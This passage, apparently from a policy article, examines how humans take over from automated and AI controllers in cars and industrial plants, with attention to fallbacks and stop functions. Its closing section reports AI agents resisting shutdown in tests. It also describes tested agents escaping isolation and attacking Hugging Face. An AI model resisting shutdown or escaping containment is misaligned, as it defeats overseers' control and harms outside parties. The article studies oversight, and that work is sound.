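Such a response went wrong in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

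Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes. Exponent found that the car had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Its software was programmed to pull out of traffic after that kind of collision. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in one of the car's cameras throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as belonging to a person.

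Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The next month Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

Pulling over to the kerb is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, where the car can cause another crash and block an ambulance. But it was the wrong action with a person under the car, which the system had not detected. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the system took an action that would have been sensible if its assessment of the situation had been correct.

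Regulation 157 did not apply to the Cruise car, and its rules might not have prevented the dragging. Once a minimum risk manoeuvre has brought a car to a standstill, the regulation lets it move again only if a person drives it. But the Cruise car first stopped by emergency braking, after which the regulation allows a car to drive off automatically. A separate, more useful clause requires the system to respond to a collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise, for instance by stopping where traffic law demands it, and to request a takeover.

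That clause depends on the system correctly identifying the collision, and a takeover request would have been pointless in a car with nobody in it. A simpler rule would require the car to stay still after any contact that might involve a person, until a human has checked. This would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily, but delaying traffic is a much smaller harm than dragging someone.

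The reporting duties in the new rules may not fully capture this kind of failure either. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, commented on a draft list of events that manufacturers must report. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that manufacturers had to report failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. The item did not cover a vehicle that reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. A collision that injures someone would presumably be reportable on other grounds, but a car that nearly hits a cyclist while pulling over and then parks correctly could count as a success.

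SAE also asked for guidance clarifying that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The alternative would be to let a car with a driver stop in a less safe location on the assumption that the driver will deal with it, even though that driver has just failed to respond for at least ten seconds.

### Applying the model to a plant

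The ten-second figure doesn't carry over to an industrial plant. A driver is already in the seat, facing the road, with the controls within reach and a task most adults can do. An overseer may be in another building and may have to diagnose a fault in a process nobody can see directly. The 30 minutes that British nuclear inspectors expect is a better starting point for a control room, though a utility would still have to test it on its own staff.

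The order of the calculation does transfer. Regulation 157 starts from the moment when a known event will stop the system from working, and requires the request early enough for both the wait and the automatic stop. For a plant, this gives

latest request = end of safe automatic operation − (time allowed for the overseer + time the fallback needs)

Suppose an AI controller at a waterworks loses a sensor and can safely keep dosing on an estimate for two hours. The utility allows its overseer 40 minutes to respond, and the automatic fallback takes 20 minutes, so the controller must request a takeover within the first hour. If it waits 90 minutes for the sensor to recover, only 30 minutes remain for the response and the fallback, which together need 60.

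Deciding what the fallback should do is harder. On a road, stopping is usually safer than driving on with a system that can't handle the situation, so one manoeuvre covers most failures. At a waterworks, however, neither stopping the chemical dose nor holding it at its last level is reliably safe, so the plant might have to close its outlet and let the town draw on stored water until the tank runs low.

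Each plant therefore needs its own fallback, and possibly several for different failures. Even for cars, the regulation requires only a stopping place with "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which can be the car's own lane on a motorway. A safe state, as the term is used for machines, is a stronger condition. The provider of an AI controller might be able to promise only the weaker condition, and should then state what risk remains.

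The takeover model also depends on the system detecting when it needs help. A lane keeping system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand over, and its manufacturer must list the types of situation in advance. A model trained on data can be wrong without signalling uncertainty, so it sends no request and the driver's time to respond never starts. The Cruise car had a different form of this problem, since it misidentified the type of collision and responded confidently.

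An industrial plant can reduce its dependence on the AI controller more easily than a car can, because simple instruments with no connection to the controller could issue the takeover request, start the countdown and trigger the fallback if nobody responds.

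## AI systems in service: plant controllers and recorded incidents

The pilots, pipeline staff and reactor operators in the older cases took over from automation that followed rules engineers had written. AI controllers that learned from data now run some cooling systems and parts of a few chemical and gas plants, and operators there may have to take over from them. The companies involved have explained in some detail how these controllers save energy and how operators can switch them off, but have published almost nothing about what happened when operators switched them off.

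### Three learned controllers

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began using a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. Operators checked and applied the recommendations themselves, and they found this too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and picks the most efficient settings that satisfy its safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks those settings against a second set of limits.

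*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google adapted this approach for two other sites, a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, which supplied the building controls. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of past actions which ones bring the most reward, in this case the lowest energy use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without firmer public evidence, although Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the one in that system. In both systems a trained network's predictions determine the settings, so the label makes little difference to an overseer.

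The building controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings themselves and 24 on measurements that the settings would affect. It could guarantee the first kind by never choosing a forbidden setting. For the second kind it relied on forecasts by ten neural networks, looking 15 minutes ahead. Where a measurement had an upper limit, the controller accepted a choice only if

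average forecast + standard deviation of the forecasts ≤ limit

Suppose the water must not get warmer than 45°F. If the networks forecast 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the controller adds the two to get 45.1°F and rejects the choice. It therefore stays further from a limit when the networks disagree. This gives no protection if all ten networks make the same mistake. In one trial, the controller kept within the 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

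The third system runs part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, developed the system's learning method with a Japanese research institute. The AI controls two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat. This account comes from a Control Global article, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with Yokogawa's support.

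Engineers trained the Yokkaichi controller on a simulator. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted. After that, the controller began moving the valves itself, within fixed limits. An ENEOS manager said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", and the plant's alarms and interlocks, which automatically block or stop dangerous operations, remain active.

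### How operators leave AI control

| | Google data centres | Two commercial sites | Yokkaichi column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | A deliberately narrow range, with two layers of checks | 59 limits on settings, 24 on measurements | Fixed limits; liquid level within 5% of its target |
| Way out of AI control | Operators can exit at any time; automatic exit if the AI violates a safety limit | Manual exit at any time; automatic exit after a serious violation or if the AI finds no permitted setting | Operators can stop the AI |
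| What takes over | Conventional rules | Conventional rules | Conventional control system, probably with operators adjusting the two valves |
| Published record of handovers | None | Daily planned handovers, but no results for the two hours after each and no count of unplanned exits | No manual takeover in the first 35 days; no count since |

When an operator switches off the AI in either of the two cooling systems, control passes to the rule-based program that ran the cooling before, so the operator does not have to run the plant by hand. Google designed the transfer to avoid sudden changes. The operator is choosing between two automatic systems, which is much easier than what the Air France copilots had to do. The arrangement also fills a gap in Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not require a provider to specify what takes over when an AI system stops.

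A conventional fallback controller still has to work from whatever state the AI leaves the system in. At the commercial sites, Trane modified the building's control system so that it could switch safely between the AI and the conventional controller. If Trane or the researchers disabled the AI because they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, Trane had to flip a switch by hand before the AI could resume. Machine builders similarly require that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine.

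Yokkaichi is a harder case because the conventional system there could never automate the two valves. An operator who stops the AI probably has to take over fully, going back to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes while allowing for the weather and changes in the raw material.

### The missing handover data

Gamble and Gao report that Google's energy savings grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. They do not report how often operators left AI control, why they did so, or what happened to the temperature afterwards.

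The trial at the commercial sites produced some of this information, but the researchers left it out of their results. For three months at each site, they switched daily between the AI and the conventional controller, so each plant must have gone through dozens of handovers. They discarded the two hours of data after each handover to keep one controller's effects from distorting the other's results. That was sensible for measuring energy savings, which were 9% at one site and 13% at the other, but the discarded data would have shown how smoothly the plant settled under its new controller.

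Luo and colleagues also mention unplanned exits from AI control but do not count them. Sometimes the limits conflicted, so the AI had no permitted setting and handed control back. Bad sensor data caused other problems, some of which the team noticed only when the system removed the AI from control. The unplanned exits would be more informative than the planned handovers, because a scheduled switch does not test whether anyone can cope with a fault.

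The Yokkaichi controller ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. In *Yokogawa's "A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during those days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of and this made them nervous. They had a working stop function but asked before using it. Leaving the AI on was probably right, since its choices turned out well. But the absence of takeovers partly reflects decisions not to intervene, and it does not show how well anyone would have run the column after stopping the AI.

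ENEOS says the controller has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. In the first year it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than operators had. This is strong evidence of reliability, even though the supplier has an interest in reporting success. But operators have had little reason to adjust the valves by hand since 2022, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about, and neither account of the project mentions them practising it.

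More plants are adopting such controllers. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process removes carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide, so a failed takeover could do much more harm there than in an office building. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, along with less manual intervention.

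Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) indicates that other suppliers are moving in the same direction. On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa made reinforcement-learning control a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). Operators watch the AI from their usual screens, as they would a conventional control loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so the function could spread well beyond a few showcase plants. Some customers may not repeat Yokkaichi's six months of human review.

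### Operating points nobody has run by hand

An optimiser saves energy partly by finding settings that people have not tried. A Google data-centre operator was amazed to see the AI use winter weather to make colder water than normal. At the commercial sites, the AI sometimes ran the cooling towers harder so the chillers could use less power. Staff at Yokkaichi say their AI makes valve movements that "humans would never think of", and that they learn from watching it.

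These are real improvements, but they complicate a takeover. An experienced operator judges a plant partly by what is normal for it, and the AI may have moved it into a state the operator has never had to control. An operator could mistake an unusual but effective setting for a fault and stop the AI needlessly. Staff who are used to such settings could make the more dangerous opposite mistake and dismiss a real fault as the AI's doing, much as Enbridge's staff dismissed a broken pipe as column separation.

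Efficient settings can also leave less time to respond. If a measurement drifts towards a limit at a steady rate after a fault, then

time available = distance to the limit ÷ rate of drift

Suppose the water must stay below 45°F and warms by 0.1°F a minute once the cooling fails. An operator has 30 minutes before it reaches the limit if the conventional controller was holding it at 42°F, but only five if the AI was holding it at 44.5°F to save energy. This example is invented, but at one commercial site the AI did sometimes try to keep the water as warm as its 45°F limit allowed.

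That site also shows that Bainbridge's warning, that a controller can conceal a developing fault by correcting for it, applies to learned controllers. The sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the one on the shared pipe, where the limit applied. The AI learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the pipe. An operator who saw only the chiller setting might have thought the AI was breaking the limit. Researchers found the reason by studying the AI's decisions. If a technician later corrected the chillers' sensors, the same setting could suddenly produce water that was too warm, at least until the AI adjusted.

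The researchers also retrained the building AI daily, and it used 5% of its decisions to test settings that looked promising but uncertain. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 experiments a day. What an overseer learned about its behavior one month might not hold the next. The Yokkaichi team instead trained its model on a simulator and introduced a more stable version after a maintenance shutdown, so the operators at least knew when the model had changed.

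Google kept its AI within a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. Before letting the AI use a new range, a plant could require a test in which someone switches it off in that range and shows that the fallback, or the operator, can take over. Nobody has published measurements of how long operators need to take over from a learned plant controller, or whether they need longer than with older automation.

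### Montana drops the return to human control

Montana's legislature considered requiring a tested fallback for AI in critical infrastructure, then removed it. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Daniel Zolnikov introduced it in January 2025, would have required organisations using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to do two things:

- disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time";
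- keep operating the facility without the AI, under a plan with a fallback that they tested and reviewed every year.

It also directed them to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt. "Reasonable" is vague, but the testing duty would have gone further than anything in Article 14. Perez finds that neither AI laws nor existing business continuity rules require utilities to maintain essential services while their AI is off.

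MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that the legislature removed the duty to return to human control from Senate Bill No. 212. Zolnikov requested an amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which could mislead anyone who does not read the final text.

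The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. The deployer has to do this "after deploying the system", so the AI can already be running the plant before work on the policy begins. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The act doesn't require a stop function, a fallback or a test. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) contains the same wording.

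Even this duty applies only to "critical" AI, meaning AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The act does not define "consequential decision", and it excludes AI intended for a "narrow procedural task". The operator of a dosing controller could argue that adjusting a pump is such a task.

The amendments may also make it harder for Montana to restore the duty by regulation. The act's main purpose is to limit state and local restrictions on computing to those that are necessary for a compelling government interest. The introduced bill's list of such interests included the ability to shut down an AI system and return the facility to human control. The final act replaces that item with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still argue that a tested fallback is necessary, but without the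 legislature's explicit support.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Accounts of plant controllers come mostly from companies whose systems worked. Perez studied failures using the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether someone could have stopped it. Perez excluded 187 of these incidents because AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

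Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 recorded incidents, or about 80%. Of the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended the system in 76, government agencies stopped it in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or other infrastructure providers in 34. Only the remaining 32 involved a technical cut-off that worked in real time, which is closest to what Article 14 of the EU AI Act means by a stop button.

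Perez therefore counts much more as a stop than an overseer pressing a button. The database includes the two 737 MAX crashes, and Perez counts the later grounding of the aircraft as a stop, though it protected only future passengers. The distinction between what counts and what doesn't is also hard to follow in places. Perez counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. Perez does not count a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots days after one hit a child, on the grounds that the harm was already complete.

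In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but a legal or technical gap prevented it. Perez called the gap legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use, and technical if someone would have had to build the technology.

| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
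|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **All** | **506** | **126** | **80%** |

In cases of physical harm, usually nobody had built a way to stop the system in time. This supports requiring providers to build one, as Article 14 does. But the result provides little evidence about industrial plants. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots (mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice), 15 involved vehicles and nine involved robots. The remaining nine included navigation apps and missile defence.

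### How far to trust the incident figures

The database collects things that went wrong, so an operator who switches off a system before it does harm is unlikely to appear in it. The 80% of incidents without a stop is therefore not the failure rate of AI stop functions. The database also favours recent and highly visible incidents, such as deepfakes, and nobody knows what share of all AI incidents it contains. Nor is it evidence that plant controllers rarely fail, since a company may never report a failure in its control room.

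The classification is uncertain too. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models' answers had matched and changed the classification of five. These 24 were chosen for their difficulty, so the error rate may differ for the rest, but the corrections show that two models can make the same mistake. Perez generally resolved the remaining disputed cases against the article's own argument. Resolving them the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

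The overall legal share is the least secure result because it depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. One could also call the gap technical, because platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. The rule appears in both models' stated reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. The legal share would fall from 80% to about 41% if those 249 counted as technical, or to 67% if they were left out.

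Perez tests a narrower change, reversing only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement between the models. The legal share is then 68% or 77%, depending on which category those cases go in. The finding about physical harm depends much less on the rule, since most harm from such content is informational, economic or societal. But that finding is based on only 64 incidents, and Perez did not plan the breakdown by type of harm in advance.

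### Agents

Some AI agents have resisted shutdown in tests, which older machines do not do. Perez finds only two incidents in the database that resemble that resistance. In 2022 a Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising an unrelated political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is a clear example, because a car can drive off and a correction can fail without the system trying to avoid being stopped.

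A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, after Perez's data ends. During an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own defences. OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, so it could not have asked OpenAI to switch them off.
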